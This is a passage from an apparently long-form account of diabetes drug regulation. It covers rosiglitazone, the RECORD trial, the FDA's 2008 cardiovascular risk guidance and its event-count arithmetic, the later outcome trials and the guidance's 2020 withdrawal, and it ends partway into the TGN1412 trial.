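Patients who read about the meta-analysis might drop out of the trial, so the investigators published early results within weeks. *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2007) reported the following events over an average follow-up of 3.75 years, counting only those that a committee had confirmed.

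| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Comparison | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular admission or death | 217 | 202 | 1.08 (0.89 to 1.31) |
| Heart attack | 43 | 37 | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.81) |
| Cardiovascular death | 29 | 35 | 0.83 (0.51 to 1.36) |
| Heart failure | 38 | 17 | 2.24 (1.27 to 3.97) |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 93 | 96 | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.29) |

RECORD found no evidence of the feared increase in cardiovascular deaths. It confirmed that rosiglitazone causes heart failure, with about three extra cases for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Its result for heart attacks was inconclusive because the confidence interval ran from a 25% reduction to an 81% increase, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase from the meta-analysis.

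The trial's designers had expected 11% of the comparison group to have a main-outcome event each year, but the rate across the trial was only about 3%. This was partly because they had excluded some high-risk patients, and probably also because doctors were by then prescribing more heart-protecting drugs. About 10% of patients were also lost to follow-up.

Two features of the design could have hidden a harm. First, doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A committee judged events without knowing the treatment, but it could assess only the cases sent to it, and a doctor's beliefs about the drug could affect which cases were sent. Second, the main outcome included hospital admissions unrelated to treatment, such as those for heart valve disease. Suppose a drug raises heart attacks from 40 to 52, or by 30%, and each group also has 160 unrelated admissions. The total then rises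 from 200 to 212, or by only 6%. Home and colleagues acknowledged that such events make it easier to stay within a margin.

The trial's final results came in 2009, after an average follow-up of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 for the main outcome, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.16, whose upper limit was below the trial's margin of 1.20. For heart attacks the ratio was 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63, so the main question about the drug, whether it raised the risk of heart attack, was still open.

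### Restricted, then released

In September 2010, European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, while the FDA, with the same evidence, kept it on sale under new restrictions. The FDA (2011) also added information about heart attacks and other cardiovascular risks to the label. Under the restrictions, American patients could get the drug only from certain mail-order pharmacies. Rosiglitazone also left the market in India, New Zealand and South Africa.

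The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the RECORD data. The Duke team judged the events again and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In June 2013, 13 members of a joint advisory panel voted to modify the restrictions and 7 voted to remove them, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*. That November, the FDA lifted most of the limits on prescribing. In its notice, reposted as *Rosiglitazone containing diabetes medicines*, the agency acknowledged some remaining uncertainty but described its concern as "substantially reduced". The FDA (2015) ended the special programme two years later.

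Reviewing the records again could correct misjudged events, but it could not make an open trial blind or recover events that nobody had written down. *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure, cardiovascular disease*, a study of patients in primary care, calls the decision to keep rosiglitazone on the US market controversial, partly because it relied on an open trial that the manufacturer had funded. The FDA also released GSK from an obligation to run another safety trial, as MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions* noted, so the company no longer had to produce evidence that might have settled the matter.

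### The 2020 reanalysis

GSK eventually let outside researchers use its records of individual patients. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, analysed 33 trials with 21,156 patients. Earlier meta-analyses had relied on summaries of 29 of these trials, and for 26 of the 29 the researchers found more heart attacks in the individual records than in the summaries.

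| Outcome | Odds ratio in the 33 trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Heart attack, heart failure or death | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |

When Wallach and colleagues added 103 trials for which they had only summaries, the odds ratio for heart attacks fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). Adding RECORD to the original 33 trials reduced the odds ratio for the combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death from 1.33 to 1.17, though the interval still excluded 1. Including trials with no events made very little difference, so the earlier dispute over those trials mattered less than the amount of argument suggested.

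This analysis had a serious flaw of its own, which Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) admitted in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*: the team had undercounted deaths in four trials. According to a 2021 correction to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, the discrepancies in three of these trials were 28, 24 and 11 deaths. The original analysis had counted 60 deaths in all 33 trials, so it missed at least as many as it found. The team could not rerun the analysis because its permission to use the data had ended around the time it submitted the paper. The team says its overall conclusions still hold, which is reasonable for heart failure, but its odds ratios for death deserve little weight.

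The evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure is therefore strong. For heart attacks, the main estimates range from 1.09 to 1.43, which makes a modest increase more likely than not, but most of the confidence intervals include no effect. This uncertainty remains after well over 100 trials because most of them were measuring blood sugar, and combining them could not make up for the cardiovascular events that were never collected.

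### The December 2008 guidance

On 1 and 2 July 2008, long before the dispute over rosiglitazone died down, the FDA asked its advisers how companies should assess the cardiovascular risk of new diabetes drugs. According to FDAnews' *Larger and Longer Trials Needed to Reduce Cardiac Risk in Diabetes Drugs* (2008), Nissen attacked the agency's "glucose-centric" approach at the meeting and argued that treatment should reduce the complications of diabetes. Most advisers thought it reasonable to require an upper confidence limit between 1.2 and 1.4. They also suggested longer trials with more patients at high cardiovascular risk.

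In December, the FDA issued *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) as final guidance for immediate use. The agency still accepted HbA1c as evidence that a drug worked, but it now also asked companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that the drug did not increase cardiovascular risk to an unacceptable extent. It left out type 1 diabetes because patients who make no insulin need it immediately to survive, and a long safety trial may not be practical.

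For new trials in phases 2 and 3, the guidance made several recommendations:

- An independent committee should judge possible cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Companies could add other events, such as urgent procedures to open blocked arteries.
- Trials should include older patients, patients with advanced diabetes and patients with some kidney impairment. They have more events, and they are also likely to take the drug once it is on sale.
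- Controlled trials would probably have to run longer than the usual three to six months, for example at least two years.
- Companies should plan from the start to combine their trials in a meta-analysis.

Each of these recommendations addressed a weakness in the rosiglitazone evidence. The company would then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, and the interval's upper end would determine the next step.

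| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company should collect more data before applying for approval, if necessary in a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug if its benefits justify the risks, but generally requires a further trial afterwards to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally does not need a further cardiovascular trial |

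The trial after approval would be a postmarketing requirement under section 505(o)(3), so the company would be legally required to run it. The FDA also warned against looking only at the upper limit. An estimate of 1.5 would not reassure the agency, even with an upper limit below 1.8. The lower limit would then be above 1.25 (1.5 divided by 1.2), which would show that the drug does harm.

The guidance gives no reason for the 1.8 margin. It seems to have been a compromise, since a trial needs only about a fifth as many events to meet it as to meet a margin of 1.3, so a useful drug could reach patients sooner. European regulators updated their diabetes guideline in 2012 with similar expectations but no fixed margins, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015).

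The FDA applied the guidance to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, even if its trials had given no cause for concern. Hardly any diabetes drug had been through a trial that could have revealed a cardiovascular risk, so the lack of a warning sign meant little. The concern also extended beyond one family of drugs, because tolbutamide belonged to a different family from muraglitazar and rosiglitazone. There was still an argument for a narrower rule, since those two drugs acted on the same receptor and many related compounds had failed because they were toxic. Even within that family the risk seemed to vary, as pioglitazone, rosiglitazone's closest competitor, had shown a trend towards fewer cardiovascular events in a large trial.

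### Where 122 and 611 events come from

The number of events needed for each margin follows from the width of the confidence interval. With two equal groups and *E* events in total, the logarithm of the hazard ratio has a standard error of about 2/√*E*, so an estimate passes a margin *M* if:

ln(estimate) + 1.96 × 2/√*E* < ln *M*

If the drug makes no difference, ln(estimate) varies around zero, and 90% of the time it is below 1.28 standard errors. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, there must be room under the margin for both 1.96 and 1.28 standard errors:

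(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*E* = ln *M*

*E* = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)² ≈ 42 / (ln *M*)²

The logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588, which gives about 122 events. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, which gives about 611 (610 with the rounded figures above).

If 2% of patients have an event each year, a company needs 6,100 patient-years to collect the 122 events required for the margin of 1.8, such as 3,050 people followed for two years. For 1.3 it needs 30,550 patient-years, or roughly 7,600 people followed for four years. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, aimed to rule out 1.8 before approval. It enrolled 3,297 patients and was to continue until they had at least 122 events and the last patient had completed two years.

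A trial's cost depends heavily on the yearly event rate. In the early RECORD results, about 1.1% of patients a year had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. At that rate, 611 events would take about 54,000 patient-years, more than three times the follow-up RECORD had by then, compared with about 15,000 at a rate of 4%. Companies therefore had a strong incentive to enrol people who already had heart disease, separate from any reasoning in the guidance about who would eventually use the drug.

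The formula applies only to a drug that has no effect on risk. The same reasoning gives the chance that a drug that raises or lowers risk by a given amount would pass.

| True hazard ratio | Chance of passing 1.8 with 122 events | Chance of passing 1.3 with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.43 | 25% | 0.1% |

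A drug that raised cardiovascular risk by 43% would have about a one-in-four chance of passing the 1.8 margin. It would almost certainly fail the 1.3 margin, but perhaps only after several years on sale. A drug that raised risk by 10% would pass the 1.3 margin about half the time. If 2% of patients would otherwise have a cardiovascular event each year, a 10% increase means two extra events for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, and a 30% increase means six. An outcome trial large enough to satisfy the FDA could therefore miss a harm hundreds of times more common than torsade was with terfenadine.

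### What the older trial programmes could rule out

The companies developing the diabetes drugs saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin had planned their trials before the guidance. When FDA reviewers searched the files for cardiovascular events in 2008, they found 40 for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Investigators had reported these events as side effects, but no committee had confirmed them. The patients were also at fairly low risk. Only 3% to 13% of patients in the main saxagliptin trials had a history of coronary artery disease, the liraglutide trials excluded people with significant cardiovascular disease, and the alogliptin trials excluded anyone with a recent heart attack.

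The table shows roughly what increases in risk could be ruled out with so few events if each drug had been tested in two equal groups. The third column assumes that the events were split evenly between the groups.

| Drug | Events | Upper end of the interval | Chance that a harmless drug would pass 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 46% |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 44% |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 24% |

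Even with patients split equally between the drug and the comparison, none of the three programmes would have met the margin, and the alogliptin programme could not have ruled out a doubling of risk. Real programmes often put more patients on the new drug, which widens the interval further. With two patients on the drug for each one on the comparison, the upper limits become about 1.93, 1.96 and 2.66. Before 2008 the FDA would have correctly seen no sign of harm in counts like these, but it could have learned little about the risk from them.

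### Would rosiglitazone have passed?

Rosiglitazone's original application would probably have failed the 2008 rule. The five trials that Nissen and Wolski took from it had 1,967 patients on the drug and 793 in the comparison groups. If those patients stayed in the trials for six months on average and had events at 2% a year, the trials would have produced about 28 events. With groups that uneven, the upper limit would have been about 2.3 even if the drug had no effect. GSK would have had to run a larger trial before approval, and doctors would have learned about the drug's risks before writing millions of prescriptions.

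But rosiglitazone would have narrowly passed if that larger trial had been RECORD. In the early results, the upper limit for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 1.29, just below the stricter margin of 1.3. With 189 confirmed events, a drug with no effect had only about a 44% chance of meeting that margin, and moving a single event from the comparison group to the rosiglitazone group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.32. However, the limit fell to 1.24 when Home and colleagues included cases still awaiting judgement, and the complete trial also found no increase in these events.

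On the existing figures, rosiglitazone met the requirement it had prompted. The FDA might not have accepted RECORD as it stood, however, because doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient received and the trial excluded some of the high-risk patients the guidance called for. A blinded trial in sicker patients could have had a different result. The evidence against rosiglitazone is strongest for heart failure, which was not among the three events that every company had to count under the guidance.

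## What the diabetes outcome trials found, and why the FDA withdrew the rule

Between 2013 and 2017, investigators published nine large outcome trials of diabetes drugs covered by the FDA's 2008 guidance. More than 87,000 patients took part. None of these trials found the excess of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that had worried the FDA, but several found harms and benefits that the guidance did not address. The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2020.

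### No excess of heart attacks and strokes

The nine drugs belong to three families. DPP-4 inhibitors slow the breakdown of gut hormones that prompt the body to release insulin after a meal. GLP-1 receptor agonists imitate one of those hormones. SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine.

The table gives each trial's published result for major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE), which usually means cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal stroke. TECOS and ELIXA also counted hospital admissions for unstable angina.

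| Trial | Drug | Family | Patients | Hazard ratio for MACE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | DPP-4 | 16,492 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | DPP-4 | 5,380 | 0.96 (upper limit 1.16) |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | DPP-4 | 14,671 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| ELIXA | Lixisenatide | GLP-1 | 6,068 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | GLP-1 | 9,340 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
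| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide | GLP-1 | 3,297 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| EXSCEL | Exenatide, weekly | GLP-1 | 14,752 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | SGLT2 | 7,020 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| CANVAS | Canagliflozin | SGLT2 | 10,142 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) |

The highest upper limit is 1.17, so every drug met the FDA's stricter margin of 1.3. In four trials the whole interval is below 1, which is evidence that the drug prevented some of these events.

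The trials were this precise because they recorded so many cardiovascular events. According to the FDA, the saxagliptin trial recorded 1,222, compared with the 40 its reviewers had found in 2008. The counts were 1,302 compared with 38 for liraglutide, and 621 compared with 18 for alogliptin.

When researchers pooled the early trials of saxagliptin, patients on the drug had significantly fewer major cardiovascular events than the comparison group. That apparent benefit disappeared in a later trial with more events. Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013), in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, followed 16,492 patients for a median of 2.1 years and counted 613 events on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo, even though HbA1c was slightly lower on the drug throughout.

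Nine clean results are weaker evidence about the next diabetes drug than they seem. If a fraction *p* of new drugs would fail such a trial, the chance that nine in a row pass is (1 − *p*)⁹, which is still 5% when *p* is 28%. Drugs in the same family also resemble each other, so the nine trials are not fully independent tests. The rule may also have kept some harmful drugs out of the table, because a company that expected to run an outcome trial had a reason to abandon a doubtful molecule early, and nobody can count the drugs dropped this way.

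A more worrying result came from a trial of ITCA 650, an implanted device that releases exenatide. Among about 4,000 patients, the hazard ratio for MACE or admission for unstable angina was 1.21, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.63. The upper limit was below the 1.8 margin for approval, but in 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 19 to 0 that the device's benefits did not outweigh its risks, which also included kidney injury. EXSCEL found no such increase with weekly injections of the same drug, so the result may have been due to chance or the device.

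### Heart failure with saxagliptin

SAVOR-TIMI 53 did find one cardiovascular harm. In the saxagliptin group, 289 patients went into hospital for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.27, 1.07 to 1.51). That is about 3.5 extra patients for every 1,000 treated for a year, close to the excess of heart failure that RECORD had found with rosiglitazone.

The 2008 guidance did not require companies to count heart failure. Scirica, Braunwald and colleagues note in *Heart Failure, Saxagliptin, and Diabetes Mellitus* that few diabetes trials had set out to record it and have a committee confirm the cases. SAVOR-TIMI 53 did both, and counted heart failure as part of a broader secondary outcome that also included admissions for unstable angina and procedures to open blocked arteries. The hazard ratio for that broader outcome was only 1.02, so the harm appeared only when heart failure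 was analyzed separately.

Scirica and colleagues called the finding unexpected and warned that it might be a false positive, because they had compared the groups on many outcomes. They listed 11 main clinical outcomes. If these were independent and saxagliptin affected none of them, the chance that at least one would look as extreme as heart failure did would be about 7%, which is low, but not low enough to rule out a false positive.

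Trials of related drugs had mixed results. EXAMINE found an increase of similar size with alogliptin, but the trial was shorter and the result was not statistically significant. TECOS found no increase with sitagliptin (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.83 to 1.20). In 2016 the FDA added heart failure warnings to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin. Saxagliptin probably raises the risk modestly, but the mechanism is unclear and no second trial of that size has tested the drug.

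### Amputations and eye complications

In CANVAS, 6.3 of every 1,000 patients on canagliflozin had an amputation each year, against 3.4 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.97 (1.41 to 2.75). Most of the patients who had amputations lost a toe or part of a foot. The FDA put a boxed warning on the drug in May 2017.

The next large trial of canagliflozin, CREDENCE, enrolled 4,401 patients with diabetic kidney disease and published its results in 2019. The amputation rates were 12.3 per 1,000 patients a year on canagliflozin and 11.2 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.79 to 1.56). CREDENCE also showed that the drug protects the kidneys. In August 2020 the FDA removed the boxed warning but kept a lesser one, because it judged that the risk was lower than it had first appeared, particularly if doctors monitored patients' feet.

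CREDENCE did not show that CANVAS was wrong. During the trial, its organisers told investigators to check patients' feet and pause the drug if they found a problem, which may have prevented some amputations. Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives a hazard ratio for amputation of about 1.5, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.9. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the average is only a rough guide.

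EMPA-REG OUTCOME found no increase in amputations with empagliflozin, a drug of the same family. The FDA said it could not tell whether the drugs themselves differed, because CANVAS followed patients for longer and the two trials recorded amputations differently.

The eye complications in SUSTAIN-6 were more surprising, because the FDA accepts lower HbA1c as evidence of benefit partly on the grounds that it protects the eyes. Semaglutide lowered HbA1c, but 50 patients on the drug had complications of diabetic eye disease, such as bleeding inside the eye, compared with 29 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.76, 1.11 to 2.78).

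A likely explanation is that patients' glucose fell quickly. Earlier trials of intensive insulin treatment had shown that a rapid fall can temporarily worsen existing eye disease, even though patients benefit in the long run. In SUSTAIN-6, 66 of the 79 patients with complications already had eye disease when they joined. A two-year trial could not show whether semaglutide's effect would reverse in the same way, so Novo Nordisk, the drug's manufacturer, set up a five-year trial to find out.

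### Fewer deaths with empagliflozin

The largest surprise was a benefit, which Zinman (2015) reports from EMPA-REG OUTCOME, a trial of empagliflozin. The trial included 7,020 patients, almost all of whom already had cardiovascular disease. Two-thirds took the drug and one-third a placebo, for a median of 2.6 years. The investigators planned first to rule out a 30% increase in MACE and, if they succeeded, to test for a reduction.

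| Outcome | Empagliflozin (4,687 patients) | Placebo (2,333 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 490 (10.5%) | 282 (12.1%) | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| Cardiovascular death | 172 (3.7%) | 137 (5.9%) | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.77) |
| Death from any cause | 269 (5.7%) | 194 (8.3%) | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Admission for heart failure | 126 (2.7%) | 95 (4.1%) | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.85) |
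| Heart attack | 223 (4.8%) | 126 (5.4%) | 0.87 (0.70 to 1.09) |
| Stroke | 164 (3.5%) | 69 (3.0%) | 1.18 (0.89 to 1.56) |

The investigators estimated that doctors would need to treat 39 such patients for three years to prevent one death. This benefit would have been hard to predict from the usual markers. HbA1c was about half a percentage point lower on empagliflozin at first, and the gap narrowed later as doctors adjusted patients' other medicines. LDL cholesterol rose slightly, which would normally suggest a higher risk of heart disease.

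The results called for caution because the reduction in MACE was only just significant. The next outcome in the planned sequence of tests, MACE plus unstable angina, was not significantly reduced, so formal testing stopped before it reached deaths. More patients on placebo had also started other diabetes drugs, including insulin and sulfonylureas, and any harm from those drugs would have made empagliflozin look better. A commentary republished by the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2016) called the results fascinating but not yet sufficient to change practice. That June the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 11 that the trial had established a reduction in cardiovascular deaths, and in December the agency approved the claim.

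DECLARE-TIMI 58, a later trial of a drug in the same class, tested dapagliflozin in 17,160 patients, most of whom did not yet have cardiovascular disease.

| Trial | Cardiovascular death | Admission for heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.77) | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.85) |
| CANVAS | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.06) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.87) |
| DECLARE-TIMI 58 | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | 0.73 (0.61 to 0.88) |

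All three drugs reduced heart failure admissions by about a third, and later trials found a similar benefit in people with heart failure who did not have diabetes. The fall in deaths was much less consistent. Empagliflozin may be better than the other two, or it may have looked unusually good in a very sick group of patients. The 38% reduction probably overstates how much this class of drugs reduces deaths for most people with diabetes.

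### How the trials found things nobody had asked about

Heart failure, amputations and eye disease, like heart attacks, are so common in people with diabetes that a single case wouldn't lead a doctor to suspect a drug. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, which ran at 788 hospitals and clinics, 61 more patients on saxagliptin than on placebo were admitted to hospital for heart failure. That is one extra patient for every 13 sites in about two years, too few for any individual doctor to have noticed.

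Patients are assigned to the drug at random, so with thousands of patients the two groups start out nearly identical in age, kidney function, smoking and everything else that affects health, including factors nobody measured. If one group later has clearly more of any event, the drug is the likely cause. The same is true of events nobody anticipated when designing the trial, provided that the investigators recorded them in the same way in both groups.

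Good records therefore matter as much as size. Investigators in drug trials must report every serious adverse event, including any death or hospital admission. By the end of SAVOR-TIMI 53, they had confirmed 99.1% of patients as alive or dead and lost track of only 28 people. In RECORD, they had lost track of about 10% of patients. Neither doctors nor patients in SAVOR-TIMI 53 knew who was taking saxagliptin, so suspicion of the drug could not affect who went to hospital or what staff wrote down.

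Examining every outcome in a trial also produces false alarms. A trial that compares two groups on 100 outcomes will produce about five significant differences by chance, and researchers cannot tell from that trial alone which differences are real. They need a second trial to check. Later trials of SGLT2 inhibitors confirmed the heart failure benefit and showed that the amputation risk was probably smaller than CANVAS had suggested.

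### What the trials cost

Companies rarely publish what their outcome trials cost. As a rough assumption, each patient costs $10,000 to $30,000 over the whole trial, including recruitment, clinic visits, the drug and the committees that judge events.

| | Patients | Cost at $10,000 each | Cost at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSTAIN-6 | 3,297 | $33 million | $99 million |
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | 16,492 | $165 million | $495 million |
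| All nine trials | 87,162 | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion |

At the middle of that range, an average trial would cost about $190 million, almost as much as 90 thorough QT studies. The nine trials were only some of those conducted. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) list a talk by Robert Ratner of Georgetown University entitled "After 10 Years and 26 CVOTs" (cardiovascular outcome trials). If all 26 were of average size, they would cost between $2.5 billion and $7.6 billion in total.

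Critics could fairly say that this money was spent on a negative result that the first few trials had already made fairly predictable. The three trials of DPP-4 inhibitors enrolled 42% of the patients in the table and found no cardiovascular benefit. The Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Endpoints, CV Requirements Get Special Handling At FDA-Patient Meeting* reports that diabetes advocates also asked the FDA to relax the requirement for outcome studies before approval. Companies kept developing drugs under the rule, though, and the FDA approved 13 new non-insulin drugs for type 2 diabetes in the decade after 2008.

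The trials changed treatment. Doctors once chose diabetes drugs mainly by how far they lowered glucose, and now often choose an SGLT2 inhibitor or a GLP-1 drug to protect a patient's heart or kidneys. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care include GLP-1 drugs in their plan for treating heart failure (HCPLive, 2026). In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, patients taking empagliflozin had 9.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients a year. Even if the true effect is a third of that, giving the drug to 100,000 similar patients for a year would prevent about 300 deaths.

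This is a strong argument for having run the trials but a weaker one for the rule, because the FDA had asked for evidence of safety and could not have known that some of the drugs would save lives. Companies could have looked for these benefits voluntarily, but before 2008 they seldom ran outcome trials of diabetes drugs, and an unfavourable result could ruin a product that was already selling well. Without the rule, doctors would probably have learned about the benefits years later, if at all.

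### The 2018 committee vote

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisory committee on diabetes drugs whether to keep the rule. The members thought it had been good for patients and doctors, and the minutes describe its effect as "incredibly impactful". They then voted 10 to 9 that companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk for every new drug, even if earlier trials had raised no concern. Some who voted no said they objected to including drugs whose earlier trials had raised no concern.

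All 19 wanted to change the guidance. They mainly objected that it focused on too few harms in too few kinds of patient. Companies had filled the trials with people at high risk of heart attacks and strokes to collect events quickly, so the results might not apply to the many people with diabetes at lower risk. The members also wanted trials to study heart failure, kidney disease and blocked arteries in the legs more closely.

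Most members also wanted to replace the two-step system, in which a company ruled out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval and a 30% increase afterwards. Many of them favoured a single limit before approval, such as a 50% increase. By Yanoff's figures, companies would then have needed about twice as many cardiovascular events before approval, but less than half as many overall. Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs* reported that companies might be able to avoid a separate outcome trial, but only by running longer and more extensive phase 2 and 3 trials.

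The committee could not agree on whether one drug's result should count for others in its family. Among GLP-1 drugs, for example, LEADER found that liraglutide reduced MACE, while ELIXA found that lixisenatide made no difference. But LEADER lasted about a year and a half longer and recorded 1,302 events to ELIXA's 805, and ELIXA enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. Most members thought nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to assume that one drug's effects applied to another, which is an argument for testing each drug separately.

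### The 2020 draft guidance

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. The draft drops the recommendation that every company rule out a particular increase in cardiovascular risk. The agency's main reason was that none of the outcome trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by reduced blood flow and include heart attacks. It also said that its advisers had stressed the need to base trials after approval on signs of risk, "rather than a one-size-fits-all approach". That is closer to the view of the nine advisers who lost the committee's vote than to that of the ten who won it, although the committee's votes are only advisory.

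Instead of a risk margin, the draft sets minimum numbers for the people who take the drug in trials before approval.

| What the draft asks for | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total exposure to the drug in phase 3 | 4,000 patient-years |
| Patients treated for at least one year | 1,500 |
| Patients treated for at least two years | 500 |
| Patients with moderate or severe kidney disease | 500 |
| Patients with cardiovascular disease | 600 |
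| Patients older than 65 | 600 |
| Patients in at least one of the last three groups | 1,200 |

This is far more than the general ICH standard of 100 patients treated for a year. It also includes patients with cardiovascular disease, many of whom could not join the early trials of liraglutide and alogliptin. Yanoff said in the FDA's announcement (2020) that the outcome trials had reassured millions of patients about cardiovascular safety and that the new approach would provide broader safety information.

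Broader trials are less likely to detect any one harm, though. Suppose a company meets the minimum of 4,000 patient-years, has an equally large comparison group and sees MACE in 2% of comparison patients a year. If the drug raised the risk by 43%, the figure once reported for heart attacks on rosiglitazone, the company would have about a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. With healthier patients and an event rate of 1%, the chance would be about 40%. For the increase in heart failure that SAVOR-TIMI 53 found with saxagliptin, it would be only about 25%, even if the patients were as ill as those in that trial.

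The draft partly allows for this. It still asks companies to collect cardiovascular events rigorously and have a committee judge them. If there is a specific safety concern before approval, the FDA may ask for enough events to rule out a meaningful increase in risk, and it expects to agree this with the company before phase 3 starts. But saxagliptin's early trials had suggested fewer cardiovascular events, so they would probably not have prompted such a request.

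The FDA still listed the document as a draft in May 2026. The agency's lists of new and revised drafts planned for the year include no new version, either in the *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) or in the July additions described in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). These lists do not cover final guidance, so they do not show whether the FDA is about to finalise the document. Because the agency withdrew the old guidance when it issued the draft, companies went at least six years without final guidance on this question.

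### Outcome trials since the rule ended

Companies still run outcome trials of diabetes drugs, partly because a good result now helps sell the drugs. Eli Lilly's *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults* (2026) announces that the company can market tirzepatide to lower the risk of MACE in high-risk patients with type 2 diabetes. The supporting trial enrolled more than 13,000 people and compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide, a GLP-1 drug already known to reduce that risk. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01), so tirzepatide was at least roughly as good as dulaglutide, but the trial did not show that it was better.

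The FDA can still demand a trial when it has a specific concern. In April 2026 it approved Eli Lilly's pill orforglipron for obesity and called for a post-approval safety trial. BioSpace's *Lilly’s Foundayo posts ‘outstanding’ diabetes data, possibly easing FDA safety concerns* links the request to unexpected cases of liver injury and major cardiovascular events.

Eli Lilly already had a relevant trial in patients with type 2 diabetes and excess weight. HealthDay's *EASD* (2026) reports that 4.2% of those on orforglipron had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of those on insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin. The hazard ratio was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.20. Among the trial's 2,749 participants, these percentages imply only about 125 events. The upper limit was below 1.3, the stricter margin of the 2008 rule, because the estimate was favourable. If the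 two groups had done equally well, the upper limit would have been about 1.4 and the drug would have missed that margin.

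## TGN1412 and lorcaserin, two harms that no required test was looking for

In March 2006, ten months after the ICH adopted its QT guidelines, six healthy men in London became critically ill within hours of receiving TGN1412. This experimental antibody had passed the animal and laboratory tests that regulators required before a first human trial. In 2020 the weight-loss drug lorcaserin left the US market because a trial that the FDA had ordered to check for cardiovascular harm showed a possible cancer risk.

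### The London trial

The German company TeGenero was developing TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that binds to a particular target. Its target was CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally becomes active when it recognises something foreign through its main receptor and receives a second signal through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. In rats, a similar antibody had increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and eased autoimmune disease.

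Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Six volunteers received the drug and two received a placebo. Starting at 8 a.m., staff gave the men infusions one at a time, ten minutes apart, each lasting 3 to 6 minutes. About an hour after their infusions, five of the six men on the drug developed severe headaches, and all six soon had back pain. After about four hours, their blood pressure fell.

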